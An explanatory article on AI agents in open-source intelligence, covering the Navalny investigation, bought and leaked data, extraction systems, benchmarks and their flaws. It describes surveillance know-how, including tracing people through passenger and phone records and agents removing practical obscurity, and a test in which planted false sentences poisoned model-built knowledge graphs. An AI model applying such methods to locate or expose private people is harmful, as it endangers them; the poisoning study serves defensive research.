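# AI agents for open-source intelligence: what automated analysis of public text and images can do, and the surveillance risks

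## What open-source intelligence is and how an AI agent does it

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence produced from publicly or commercially available information to answer a stated question. Sources include newspapers, company registers, satellite photographs, forum posts and databases sold by brokers. This information becomes intelligence once an analyst has selected what is relevant to the question, checked it and passed it to whoever asked. Intelligence agencies, police forces, companies and journalists produce OSINT.

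Language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and follow instructions, now do parts of that job. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. A reporter can use an agent to check a government's account of an event, but a stranger can also use it to look for someone who does not want to be found.

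### From radio monitoring to the Navalny case

The BBC began listening to foreign broadcasts shortly after the First World War. In the United States, the communications regulator received money on 26 February 1941 for a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service, whose staff transcribed, translated and analysed Axis radio. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* recounts that the service published its first analytic report on 6 December 1941. In it, analysts noted that Radio Tokyo had grown more hostile and, unlike in earlier crises, made no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts were right about the growing hostility, but the passage Mercado quotes gives no place or date for an attack.

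For the next half century the work remained mostly translation. Williams and Blum (2018), in *Defining Second Generation Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) for the Defense Enterprise*, a study for the US defence department, cite an estimate that 80 per cent of the information used to follow the collapse of the Soviet Union came from open sources, although it is unclear how anyone could have measured this. They date a second generation of OSINT from 2005, when the US government set up its Open Source Center and ordinary users were starting to fill the web with their own posts. Until then, much of the effort had gone into obtaining material, and the American service ran 20 bureaus around the world to do so. Afterwards, the difficulty was handling the volume of material and working out who had written a post and whether to believe it.

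Social media also allowed outsiders to do open-source intelligence. Eliot Higgins was an unemployed blogger and gamer, according to Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy*, when he made himself an expert on the munitions of the Syrian war. He founded the investigative group Bellingcat in 2014. Its best-known case concerns Alexey Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who fell into a coma on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. A German military laboratory and the international chemical weapons watchdog both identified a Novichok nerve agent. That December, Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020) named members of a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had made 37 trips to the same destinations as Navalny since 2017.

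Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) explains how investigators identified men who had trailed Navalny. They guessed that anyone following him would take an earlier flight than his. They compared passenger lists for flights into Novosibirsk around his arrival with tickets out of Tomsk around his planned return, and found one man in both. Two others shared that man's return booking. Two of the three names had no tax number, car or registered home linked to them, which suggested cover identities. Phone records then placed one of the men near Navalny's hotel in Tomsk on the night of the poisoning. The thirty-seven matching trips are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they do not show who administered the poison, and Russia has denied any part in the poisoning.

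### Public, bought and leaked data

Little of that evidence was public in the ordinary sense. Bellingcat says much of it came from Russia's data market, where junior staff at banks, telephone companies and police departments sell records for modest fees. GIJN's *Exposing the Navalny Poisoning* notes that the purchase started a public debate about the ethics of journalists buying personal information.

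Official definitions of OSINT have also moved towards including bought data. A US law of 2006 defined OSINT as intelligence produced from "publicly available information". *The INT of First Resort* (2024), the strategy of ODNI, the office that coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations, uses "publicly or commercially available information" instead. Williams and Blum, following earlier official documents, had already described open-source information as material that a member of the public can lawfully get by request, purchase or observation, but the strategy added buying to the definition of OSINT itself.

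Commercially available information usually means data about people that anyone, including a government, can buy from brokers. The US intelligence community's page *Commercially Available Information* defines the term more broadly to include data that a company prepares for a government's exclusive use and provides voluntarily. The definition excludes only data that the government compels, for instance by court order. "Open" in this official sense can therefore include records that the public could not obtain.

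So the word "open" describes how an investigator gets a fact, not who released it. A woman may post her own photograph, a friend may post it, a court may name her in a judgment, or an app on her phone may record her movements for a company that sells them. All four can count as open sources, but she chose to publish in only the first. The leaked phone logs in the Navalny case would hardly pass a test of lawful purchase, because sellers in the Russian market often face criminal charges. The most famous success of OSINT therefore rests partly on material outside the official definition.

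The difference matters because bought data can be very revealing. A panel advising ODNI wrote that this data covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information that agencies could once get, if at all, only by targeting a person. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a think-tank commentary, quotes the passage while arguing that intelligence services should use open sources more. Which data a government can legally buy is a separate and contested question.

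### The stages of the work

Writers on intelligence divide the process into different numbers of steps. Williams and Blum count four, and *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, lists seven. Six stages are enough to follow the argument.

The work begins with a *question*, which should be narrow enough that an answer could be wrong. *Collection* is finding material and saving it, because people delete posts. *Processing* makes the material usable, and includes translation, transcription and extraction. In extraction, a person or program identifies the events and entities (people, organisations, places and objects) in a text, along with any stated relations between entities, such as a company's ownership of a ship. Some systems store the results as a knowledge graph, a database of entities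 joined by their relations.

*Analysis* is working out what the collected material implies for the question. *Verification* tests whether the material is credible. Williams and Blum divide it into checking whether an item is what it purports to be and whether its source had access to the facts and did not intend to deceive. They rate both checks as fairly straightforward for news reports and very hard for social media. The Navalny investigators found one of their three men listed in somebody's phone contacts with "FSB" before his name. Bellingcat treated that as a lead rather than proof. It also compared personal details with databases that had leaked years earlier, before anyone had a reason to alter them.

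*Reporting* sets out the conclusion, the level of confidence in it and the sources. According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for how US agencies cite public and commercial data in their products.

### What software did before language models

Automation is much older than language models. Scrapers copy web pages in bulk, and keyword filters keep the pages that contain chosen words. Classifiers learn from hand-labelled examples to sort texts into predefined categories, and related tools pick out names of people and places. Palmieri and colleagues describe such tools as predictable but inflexible. The commercial packages that Williams and Blum surveyed in 2018 counted significant words, scored posts as positive or negative, drew networks of who wrote to whom and put posts on maps. Companies had built them mostly for advertising and brand management, and they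 were often useful for intelligence work but rarely a perfect match for it.

Each tool handled a single step, and a human carried the results from one to the next. The tools were also brittle. A filter for the words "port" and "reopened" would miss the sentence "vessel traffic has resumed" but keep an article about a reopened inquiry into port wine. Someone had to label a new set of examples before a classifier could recognise a new kind of event.

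Palmieri and colleagues trace the change to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could perform a new task from a plain-language description, without further training. One model could then translate a notice, pull out the names, compare it with another notice and draft a paragraph. With agents, the model's output also determined which search or tool came next. In its 2024 strategy, ODNI welcomed such models for summarising text and spotting themes. It also warned of inaccuracies and hallucinations, which are model-generated statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources.

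The survey found plenty of research on collection and analysis but very little on verification and reporting, the stages where somebody might catch errors introduced earlier.

### An agent's loop on an invented question

The agents in that survey follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a short note on what information it still needs, calls a tool, reads the result and writes the next note. Suppose a freight company asks when the port of Marrowby, an invented town, reopened to cargo ships after a storm on Monday 2 March.

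1. The first note records that a dated notice from whoever controls the port would settle the matter. The agent searches for the port's name together with words for storms and reopening. It finds a regional newspaper article of 4 March which expects the port to reopen on Thursday. From this it extracts an entity (the port), an event (a reopening on 5 March) and a status (expected). A forecast is not an answer, so the loop continues.

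2. A search for later pages turns up a shipping news site, which states that the port reopened on 5 March and names no source. Two pages now agree. A badly designed agent would stop here and give the wrong date. The site may simply have repeated the newspaper's forecast, in which case there is still only one source.

3. The agent opens the port's website to learn who runs it. The page names the Marrowby Harbour Authority as operator, which is a relation between two entities and tells the agent whose notices to fetch. The authority's notice of 5 March opens the inner harbour to ferries and fishing boats. It keeps the deep channel shut for a survey.

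4. "Reopened" has turned out to cover two events, and the freight company cares about the one involving cargo ships. The agent fetches the later notices. One of them opens the deep channel to cargo ships from 06:00 on Saturday 7 March.

5. The notice needs a check that does not depend on the authority's word. The company subscribes to a commercial ship-tracking service, and its records show no cargo ship entering between the storm and 7 March. The first one came in at 09:40 that morning.

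6. The agent reports that the port reopened to cargo ships at 06:00 on 7 March, cites the notice and the tracking data, and adds that some outlets give 5 March because smaller vessels could enter from then.

The answer is right because the agent continued after step 2, although no tool required it to. The answer also depended on the pages being genuine. If someone had posted a convincing fake notice, the agent would have extracted the false date just as easily, and only the ship positions could have shown that it was false. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agentic systems only on input that they assumed to be genuine.

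An agent can run the same kinds of search, extraction and cross-check on a person as on a port. The work of gathering scattered facts has long given people some protection, even when each fact was public. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, and agents can do the work it depends on with little human effort.

### Precision, recall and abstention

One correct answer is weak evidence of how good an agent is. Suppose instead that the storm had closed 100 ports and the available sources were enough to establish the reopening date for 80 of them. The agent names a date for 60 ports and gets 54 right. It abstains on the other 40, meaning that it gives no date because it judges the evidence too weak.

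Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, here 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent. Recall is the share of all possible correct answers that the agent found, here 54 out of 80, or 67.5 per cent.

If the agent is not allowed to abstain, it names a date for all 100 ports and gets 66 right. Recall rises to 82.5 per cent (66 out of 80), but precision drops to 66 per cent, and wrong answers rise from 6 to 34. For 20 of the ports there was no date to find, so abstaining was the only correct response.

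The figure that matters depends on the use. A clerk who will phone every port anyway can accept low precision. But if the system names the people behind anonymous accounts, each wrong answer implicates an uninvolved person. A single "accuracy" figure obscures this risk unless the study also reports whether the system could decline to answer and how often it did.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about AI in OSINT comes from very different kinds of sources, and people often quote one kind of result as if it were another. The age of a result also matters, because current models can usually do what older ones could, but a defence that stopped an older model may no longer work.

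| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System papers | That a design works on material its builders chose | How it fares on other material, or against people who plant false pages |
| Workflow tests and benchmarks | How often systems are right on tasks with known answers | Whether real cases resemble the tasks |
| Controlled experiments | Whether a technique, such as linking a pseudonymous account to a name, works under stated conditions | How often anyone meets those conditions outside the laboratory |
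| Consented trials | What a system finds out about real people who agreed to take part, or how they respond to it | How far volunteers resemble likely targets |
| Government records | What agencies bought, and for what declared purpose | Whether it worked, and what remains secret |
| Company reports | Misuse that an AI provider noticed and chose to publish | How much it missed |
| Behavioural studies | How people react to being watched or exposed | How long the effect lasts, and in whom |
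| Court rulings and laws | What one jurisdiction permits on given facts | Whether practice follows |
| Tests of defences | How far a measure cuts the success of the attacks that researchers tried | What an attacker does after learning of it |

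## System papers: extracting entities, events and relations

One group of system papers describes programs that handle the processing stage of open-source intelligence by turning text and pictures into searchable records. An analyst can't read 60,000 posts in an afternoon, but can search records of their contents for every event in which a given company took part.

### From a sentence to a record

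Suppose the harbour authority in the Marrowby example publishes this sentence: "The Marrowby Harbour Authority opened the deep channel to cargo ships at 06:00 on Saturday." In *entity recognition*, a program marks the people and things the sentence mentions, here the authority, the channel and the ships. *Typing* puts each into a category such as organisation, place or object. A name alone can be ambiguous. For example, Xiaomi is an electronics company, but the same Chinese word means millet.

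*Event extraction* identifies what happened. The program finds a trigger, the word that signals an event (here "opened"), chooses an event type from a fixed list and gives each participant a role. Here the authority did the opening, the channel is what it opened, and "06:00 on Saturday" is the time. *ECHO* (2026), which describes a system for news articles with photographs, defines an event record in much the same way and requires each participant to be linked to a stretch of text or a region of the picture. A record with the right event and participants is still wrong if it mixes up their roles, for example by saying that the ships opened the channel.

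*Linking* determines whether two names refer to the same thing. Security companies may give the same hacking group different names, so one report may use "Winnti Group" where another uses "APT41". *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested current models on reports about computer intrusions. When the scoring accepted known aliases, one model's precision on group names rose from 0.39 to 0.57, although its answers had not changed.

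The program can then store everything in a knowledge graph, where each entity is a node. A query can combine documents that no one person has read together, for instance to list the companies whose ships used ports run by a particular authority. But a false link spoils every query that uses it.

Most of the papers score extraction with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

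The agent that dated port reopenings with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.675 would have an F1 of 0.77. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, but readers can't tell which from the score. A system that misses half the names can get the same F1 as one that reports twice as many names as it should.

### COSINT-Agent's material and training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *COSINT-Agent*, describe a system that covers nearly the whole sequence from raw posts to a searchable graph. A user gives it a photograph, and it returns the event shown, with the time, place and background. They call it an agent, but in the usual sense of that word it is closer to a pipeline, because the steps always run in the same order and the model does not choose what to do next.

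The researchers, based mainly at Shandong University in China, collected 64,532 records and 70,346 images from ten Chinese sources. Weibo, a social network, supplied 43,698 of the records, or 68 per cent. The rest came from the defence ministry's website, a military news site and news outlets, in several cases from the outlets' military pages. Li and colleagues ranked the sources by credibility, with government sites and officially approved platforms at the top. This ranking is questionable for intelligence work, because analysts often want to check official accounts of military activity.

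They built two training sets from this material. One contains 250,747 labelled entities from text, with another 62,242 held back for testing. The other has 3,225 examples that describe an image's entities, events and scene. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and other vision-language models generated the instruction data, which people then cleaned and checked.

The team used the two sets to fine-tune Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so two graphics processors were enough for the experiments. The first stage trained the model to find entities in text and classify them by type, and the second trained it to describe entities, events and scenes in images.

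The second stage seems to account for most of the performance on entities in images. A model trained on only the 3,225 image examples reached an F1 of 0.68, and adding the first stage, with its quarter of a million labels, raised this to 0.72.

### How the system matches a photograph

The graph has three levels, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of Donald Trump raising his fist. The *entity* level holds Trump and the American flag. The *event* level describes him giving a speech with his fist raised, surrounded by security staff. The *scene* level describes the surroundings, such as an outdoor gathering under a clear sky. All three connect to a *context* node, which holds background that the picture may not show, including the date and location. The system looks up this background in the graph, whereas a geolocation model works out a place from the visible scenery.

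To find the right context, the system first asks the graph for entities with the same name and a matching type. It then collects the events and scenes linked to those entities and compares them with its own description of the photograph. For this it converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

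cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*a*| is the length of the vector. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For events, the system computes one similarity for the action and another for the whole description, and adds them with weights:

event score = *w*₁ × action similarity + *w*₂ × description similarity

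In an invented example, a photograph shows the mayor of Marrowby cutting a ribbon at the ferry terminal. The graph holds two events involving her: the terminal's opening and her inspection of storm damage there. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but here each has two: (3, 4) for the action in the photograph, (4, 3) for the opening and (5, 0) for the inspection. All three vectors have length 5.

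- For the opening, the action similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96.
- For the inspection, it is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60.

Suppose the description similarities are 0.80 for the opening and 0.84 for the inspection, because the inspection record contains more detail about the building. Matching on description alone would wrongly select the inspection. With both weights at 0.5, the opening scores 0.88 and the inspection 0.72, so the system correctly selects the opening.

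The ranking depends on the weights, however. If *w*₁ were 0.1 and *w*₂ were 0.9, both events would score 0.816, and with any less weight on the action the inspection would rank higher. Li and colleagues do not give the values they used, so another team could not reproduce the ranking exactly.

Each scene gets a single similarity score for its description. The system keeps the highest-scoring events and scenes and uses them, with the entities, to retrieve a context node.

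### The results and their limits

The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.79 at extracting entities from text, up from 0.51 before fine-tuning. The strongest competitor, Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model of similar size, scored 16 points lower, at 0.63. All the competitors had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and none had been trained on the task. The researchers used GPT-4o to help produce the training data but did not include it in the comparison.

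The scores for event and scene descriptions are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words or short phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text. On one such measure, the tuned model scored 0.66 for events, against 0.39 for the base model. But "the mayor opened the terminal" and "the mayor closed the terminal" share four of their five words and would score 0.8, while a correct description in different words could score close to zero. Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning the phrasing of its training examples during fine-tuning.

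Context matching is a better test because each answer is either the right node or the wrong one. The full system ranked the correct context first in 83 per cent of cases, and the untuned base model, using the same graph, did so in 61 per cent. Most of the difference arises because the base model found the correct context at all in only 77 per cent of cases, against 96 per cent for the tuned model. A small model with no special training can thus perform fairly well if it has a good graph to use.

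The researchers also removed parts of the matching procedure to see what each contributed:

| What the system compared | Correct context ranked first |
|---|---|
| Entities and scenes | 48% |
| Entities and events | 54% |
| All three, using only actions for events | 48% |
| All three, using only descriptions for events | 78% |
| All three, using actions and descriptions | 83% |

The correct context was among the system's candidates in 96 per cent of cases in every variant. Events and scenes therefore helped it choose between candidates it had already found. Neither was enough alone, which makes sense because a politician gives many speeches, and many take place outdoors in front of a flag. The action score, the more unusual part of the design, added five points.

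The 96 per cent also points to the main weakness of the test, which is that nearly every test photograph already had its context in the graph. Investigators often work on a photograph because nobody has yet explained it. If a well-known politician speaks in a new town, the system will find her name, collect her earlier speeches and select the most similar one, however poor the match. Li and colleagues report no test in which the right context was missing, so the 83 per cent doesn't measure how often the system would confidently attach a new photograph to an old event. For an analyst, that mistake could be worse than no answer, since reused old photographs are a common form of false evidence.

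Newer systems search the live web instead of a closed graph. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models eight tools, including text search, reverse image search and a program that reads printed text in pictures. On three sets of factual questions about images, a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 23 per cent correctly from memory and 48 per cent with the tools. GPT-5, a much stronger model from August 2025, improved only from 50 to 52 per cent.

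The researchers then had GPT-5 write more tools based on questions an agent had failed. One of them identifies the event in a photograph by checking details and searching for similar images. The new tools added another one to two points. Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's modest gain partly to its refusal to answer some questions on privacy grounds. Live search can find context that nobody has stored, but the agents in this test still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

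### From missed names to irrelevant ones

Palmieri and colleagues found no open benchmark that OSINT researchers generally use, which makes comparisons with other systems difficult. The best substitute comes from cybersecurity, where analysts have long extracted the names of hacking groups, products and software flaws from public posts, and researchers have labelled sets of examples.

*Evaluation of LLM Chatbots for OSINT-based Cyber Threat Awareness* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2024) compared chatbots from 2023 with a small neural network that Bessani, Ferreira and two colleagues had earlier trained to do the same job. GPT-4 matched the specialised network at deciding whether a Twitter post concerned computer security, with an F1 of 0.94, but it took almost 12 hours to process 31,281 posts, while the network took 43 minutes.

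GPT-4 did poorly at extracting names, scoring 0.36 on organisations and 0.43 on product versions. When a single prompt covered every kind of entity, its score fell to 0.10. The specialised network scored 0.94. Part of the gap arose because the network had learned the annotators' conventions from labelled examples and GPT-4 had not. One post reported a senator's call to kill off Adobe Flash and ended with the word "tripwire". GPT-4 listed the US Government, Adobe and Tripwire as organisations. Shafee and colleagues give this as an example of an unspecific answer, although all three are organisations named in the post.

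These scores are now out of date. In October 2026 Qian published results for two cheap current models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as a more powerful comparison. The models had to extract the hacking groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from full-length reports on intrusions. On the 93 test reports, the two cheaper models missed fairly little, finding between 81 and 98 per cent of the items in the answer key, depending on the model and the type of item.

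Precision was only 0.06 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the answer key never had more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, also had a precision of 0.06 on vulnerabilities.

The models had invented almost none of this material. Qian sorted a sample of 360 extracted items and weighted the results to represent the full output. Of these items, 65.6 per cent were background mentions, which are names that occur in the report but belong to another incident, such as an earlier attack mentioned for comparison. Another 19.9 per cent were relevant to the incident but missing from the answer key. Only 1.2 per cent had no support in the text.

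The very low precision somewhat overstates the problem, because the answer key contains only the main entities of each incident and readers might want some of the others. Instructions to extract only the main entities improved the results for hacking groups by 0.11 to 0.17, but did not help with vulnerabilities or techniques. The sorting also relied on language models rather than human experts. Even so, a model that cannot distinguish the vulnerability the attackers used from one the report merely mentions is not ready to fill a database unsupervised. The extracted relations had an F1 of only 0.05 to 0.33 against a reference graph, because each irrelevant name had become a false link.

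The models' stated confidence was little help in finding errors. Most confidence levels were above 80 per cent, but between 5 and 32 per cent of the items were correct. Counting how often an item reappeared across five extraction runs worked better. In a simulation, a reviewer who checked the most consistent fifth of the vulnerabilities would have seen 96 per cent of the correct ones. The approach failed at the top of the list of hacking groups, where 11 of the first 13 entries were wrong.

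Consistency also measures only the content of the text, which may be false. Qian inserted one false sentence into each of 45 reports, and the two cheaper models linked a planted vulnerability to the incident in 96 and 100 per cent of cases. This suggests that someone could easily poison a knowledge graph built this way.

### Coding conflict events from news

Political scientists have used programs for decades to turn news reports into records of who did what to whom. The Kansas Event Data System, an early example from the 1990s, used dictionaries of names and verbs to find an actor, an action and a target in each report. Many later programs used CAMEO, a codebook that lists the types of political action and the rules for telling them apart.

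GDELT, a large machine-coded collection of events, can mislead researchers even when its individual records are correct. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) explains that GDELT creates a separate row for each pair of actors and each type of action, so one event produces several rows. Counting rows therefore overstates the amount of conflict. The paper instead counts distinct web addresses, which gives a better estimate of the number of articles, though many articles may still describe the same battle.

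Event types are also hard to tell apart. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. Announcing the strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. A keyword filter would treat reports of all three alike because each contains the words "hunger strike".

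He and colleagues tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 1,033 such examples. The models had to choose among 15 types of action. Given only the names of the types, they had an average F1 of 0.457, about the same as an older dictionary-based program (0.463). Adding short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. An earlier system with rules hand-written for this codebook still did much better, at 0.824.

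The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the full codebook without changing their wording. This altered 21.2 per cent of the models' answers in a subset of 312 examples. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the new errors and the new correct answers roughly cancelled out, so the accuracy figures alone do not reveal the effect. Two research teams using the same model, articles and rules could disagree on about one event in five if they listed the rules in a different order.

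Errors can also favour one side of a conflict. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) compared models' classifications with the records of ACLED, a project whose researchers code political violence and check the results in several stages. The sample was 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, in six categories including battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models classified 62 to 79 per cent of events correctly. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had fine-tuned on 81,104 African events from ACLED reached 94 to 97 per cent.

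The fine-tuned models had an advantage that they would lack in practice. All the models were tested on ACLED's event summaries, which its staff write in a consistent style, and the fine-tuned ones had been trained on tens of thousands of them. Raw news reports are longer and messier, and sometimes contradict one another.

The models erred in different directions. Gemma, a small Google model, mislabelled up to 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Among events in Nigeria that ACLED records as violence against civilians, Mistral's model had a detection rate 22.5 percentage points lower when the actors were state forces than when they were other armed groups. In Cameroon there was no significant difference. A human rights organisation that used this model in Nigeria would undercount abuses by the army and police, and could not tell this from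 the model's overall accuracy of 79 per cent.

Muki and Owolabi argue that their fine-tuned models are biased as well, because they applied the label of violence against civilians much less often to state forces than to insurgents. For one model, the gap in Nigeria was 31 points. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups may really have behaved differently, and that model's error rates for them in Nigeria did not differ significantly.

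Neither study tested a model close to the current frontier, and He and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently. Given the results on intrusion reports, a stronger model would probably make fewer reading mistakes, but a reversed codebook would still be an easy and useful check.

### Events that span text and pictures

A news article may report that troops moved into a town and include a photograph of lorries on a road. Multimedia event extraction is the task of finding the event in the text and the picture, and recognising that both show the same event. An OSINT system needs this ability whenever it uses a photograph to support a written claim.

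Researchers usually measure progress on the M2E2 benchmark, which contains 245 news documents with 6,167 sentences and 1,014 images, and covers eight types of event. Reported scores had risen steadily, but *Evaluation Pitfalls and Challenges in Multimedia Event Extraction* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 studies and found that many had made the task easier. Some had used the answer key to correct their system's output before scoring it, for instance by deleting events that the annotators would not have marked. Others had trained on images and captions from the test documents.

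The most important shortcut was to test only on sentences and images known to contain an event, which reduces the 6,167 sentences to 1,086 and the 1,014 images to 391. Some studies went further and supplied sentences and images that were already paired. *Stepwise Schema-Guided Prompting Framework with Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2025), which presents a method based on a vision-language model, used 309 such pairs.

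Seeberger and colleagues re-ran several systems on the full benchmark with strict scoring. The F1 of the method tested on ready-made pairs fell from 61.0 to 15.4 on a scale of 100. Another system's F1 fell from 65.6 to 8.8. It still found 43 per cent of the events, down from 58, but its precision fell from 75.5 to 4.9 per cent, meaning that about 19 of every 20 multimedia events it reported were wrong.

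The strict rules explain some of the fall, since they require a system to identify the exact trigger word as well as the event. The re-tested systems are also older or smaller than the best current models, whose scores under these rules are unknown. But the main cause, which would affect any system, is that the input still contains irrelevant sentences and pictures, so the program has to decide for itself whether a photograph shows the event in the text. News photographs often don't. An article about today's troop movement may carry a picture of last year's exercise, and a system that pairs them wrongly treats the old picture as evidence of today's movement.

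## Workflow tests: how reliable a finished report is

A system that extracts names and events well can still write an unreliable report, because the report also depends on which pages the system opened, whether those pages were trustworthy and what the system concluded from them. Few researchers have tested the whole process.

### The survey of 74 studies

Palmieri and colleagues searched for relevant research in the first half of 2026 and collected 74 studies, but they examined only 48 in detail. Of the other 26, 14 have nothing to do with OSINT and cover subjects such as quantum computing, surgery and drug discovery. Eight are general papers on language models, and the team set aside four as irrelevant or marginal. The 48 still include a misfiled study of vehicle security. The team selected papers by expert judgement instead of taking everything a database search returned, and one person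 did all the screening, so another team would probably end up with a somewhat different set.

The survey includes 14 papers on collection and 12 on analysis, but only six on verification, five on reporting and four on human review. Some papers are counted more than once.

The agent design that the survey treats as the most complete is by the survey's own lead authors. *A Framework for Embedding Generative and Agentic AI in Open Source Intelligence*, by Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, uses the search for missing persons as its test case and reports better coverage, accuracy and speed than conventional methods. But the survey acknowledges that the team did not disclose the test tasks, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

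### The only measured hallucination rate

More than twenty of the 48 studies name hallucination as a major concern, but only one measured how often it occurs in the finished output of an OSINT system. *The impact of artificial intelligence on OSINT technologies* (Allam, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Luiss University in Rome, reported a rate of 4 per cent.

Allam's system combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of from memory alone. The conditions were favourable because Allam had assembled the documents for the purpose, whereas an agent searching the open web also finds outdated, copied and deceptive pages. The collection is private, so other researchers can't check the result.

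The system also failed to finish 11 per cent of its tasks. If those were the difficult ones, the 4 per cent hallucination rate applies only to the easier work. Factual accuracy was 92 per cent, which suggests that the hallucination rate leaves out some false statements, perhaps those that repeat a mistake in a fetched document.

The figure shows that one system did fairly well on selected material, but it could easily be misquoted as an error rate for AI in OSINT generally.

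### Multiple-choice tests and analysts' work

The survey's main argument about testing rests on two cybersecurity benchmarks whose results seem to conflict. *CyberMetric* (2024) tested 25 models on multiple-choice security questions. According to the survey, GPT-4o got 91.25 per cent right and human experts averaged 72.24 per cent.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the survey describes a test of 2,000 questions, but the 30 human participants answered a version with only 80. They worked from memory, and some had no experience in security. The best of the experienced participants scored 88.75 per cent. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from standards documents, books and research papers. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), the versions with more than 500 questions lack the additional human checking that the smaller ones received.

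Developers have kept using the benchmark. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes it in a wider set of tests for security agents, and *RedSage* (2026) uses it to evaluate a specialised model. It remains a reasonable test of knowledge. But its questions are multiple choice, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify a suspect without being given four options, as an analyst investigating a break-in has to.

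*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, who typically need several hours to analyse one incident. The analysts decide which incoming articles deserve attention, search for more material and then draft a report. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models they had fine-tuned on the company's security data. The table gives results for GPT-4o and o3-mini only.

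| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing articles: precision | 36% | 40% |
| Choosing articles: recall | 99% | 91% |
| Searching: pages with new information, per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Drafting: precision on technical traces, such as file fingerprints | 82% | 85% |
| Drafting: precision on attack techniques | 28% | 35% |
| Drafting: recall on attack techniques | 23% | 18% |
| Drafting: accuracy of the account of how the attack happened (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.6 |
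| Drafting: accuracy of the profile of the attackers (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o could still save analysts reading despite its low precision in choosing articles. The published rates imply that analysts wanted 99 of the 488 articles and that GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted 273, including 98 of the 99. Analysts would therefore have had 215 fewer articles to read and missed one they needed. GPT-4o was less selective when given the full text, finding all 99 but accepting 326.

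Models had more serious problems with drafting. In one case a model gave the identifier of a software update as the fingerprint of a malicious file, which could send an investigator looking for a file that does not exist. Models also explained how an attack happened better than who was behind it. The o3-mini profiles of attackers scored 4.8 for clarity, 3.7 for accuracy and 3.0 for crediting sources, so a reader who judged them by their clarity would have trusted them too much. However, the published scores for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o agree to within 0.001 on all six criteria for these profiles, so one set may be a copying error.

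In their survey, Palmieri and colleagues conclude that no model produced reports good enough for analysts on complex questions of who was responsible for an attack. GPT-4o marked the reports, using criteria that experts had helped to write, although the survey describes the marks as analysts' judgements. In a check of about 100 articles, experts agreed with GPT-4o's marks more than 95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues themselves call the explanations of how attacks happened acceptable, so the survey's conclusion should not apply to every part of a report.

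All four models are much weaker than current ones, which would probably write better profiles. The tendency to include too much may last longer, since Qian found it in October 2026 in newer models reading similar material.

### How an early error spreads

If the agent in the Marrowby example had put the wrong date into its next search, it would have found more copies of the same forecast, and each would have looked like confirmation.

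The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked chatbots where, when and by whom press photographs had been taken. One photograph showed the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Grok noticed the Spanish-looking buildings and a European number plate, but gave more weight to a passer-by's "Venice Beach" shirt and placed the scene in Venice, Italy. Across the test, a model that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too.

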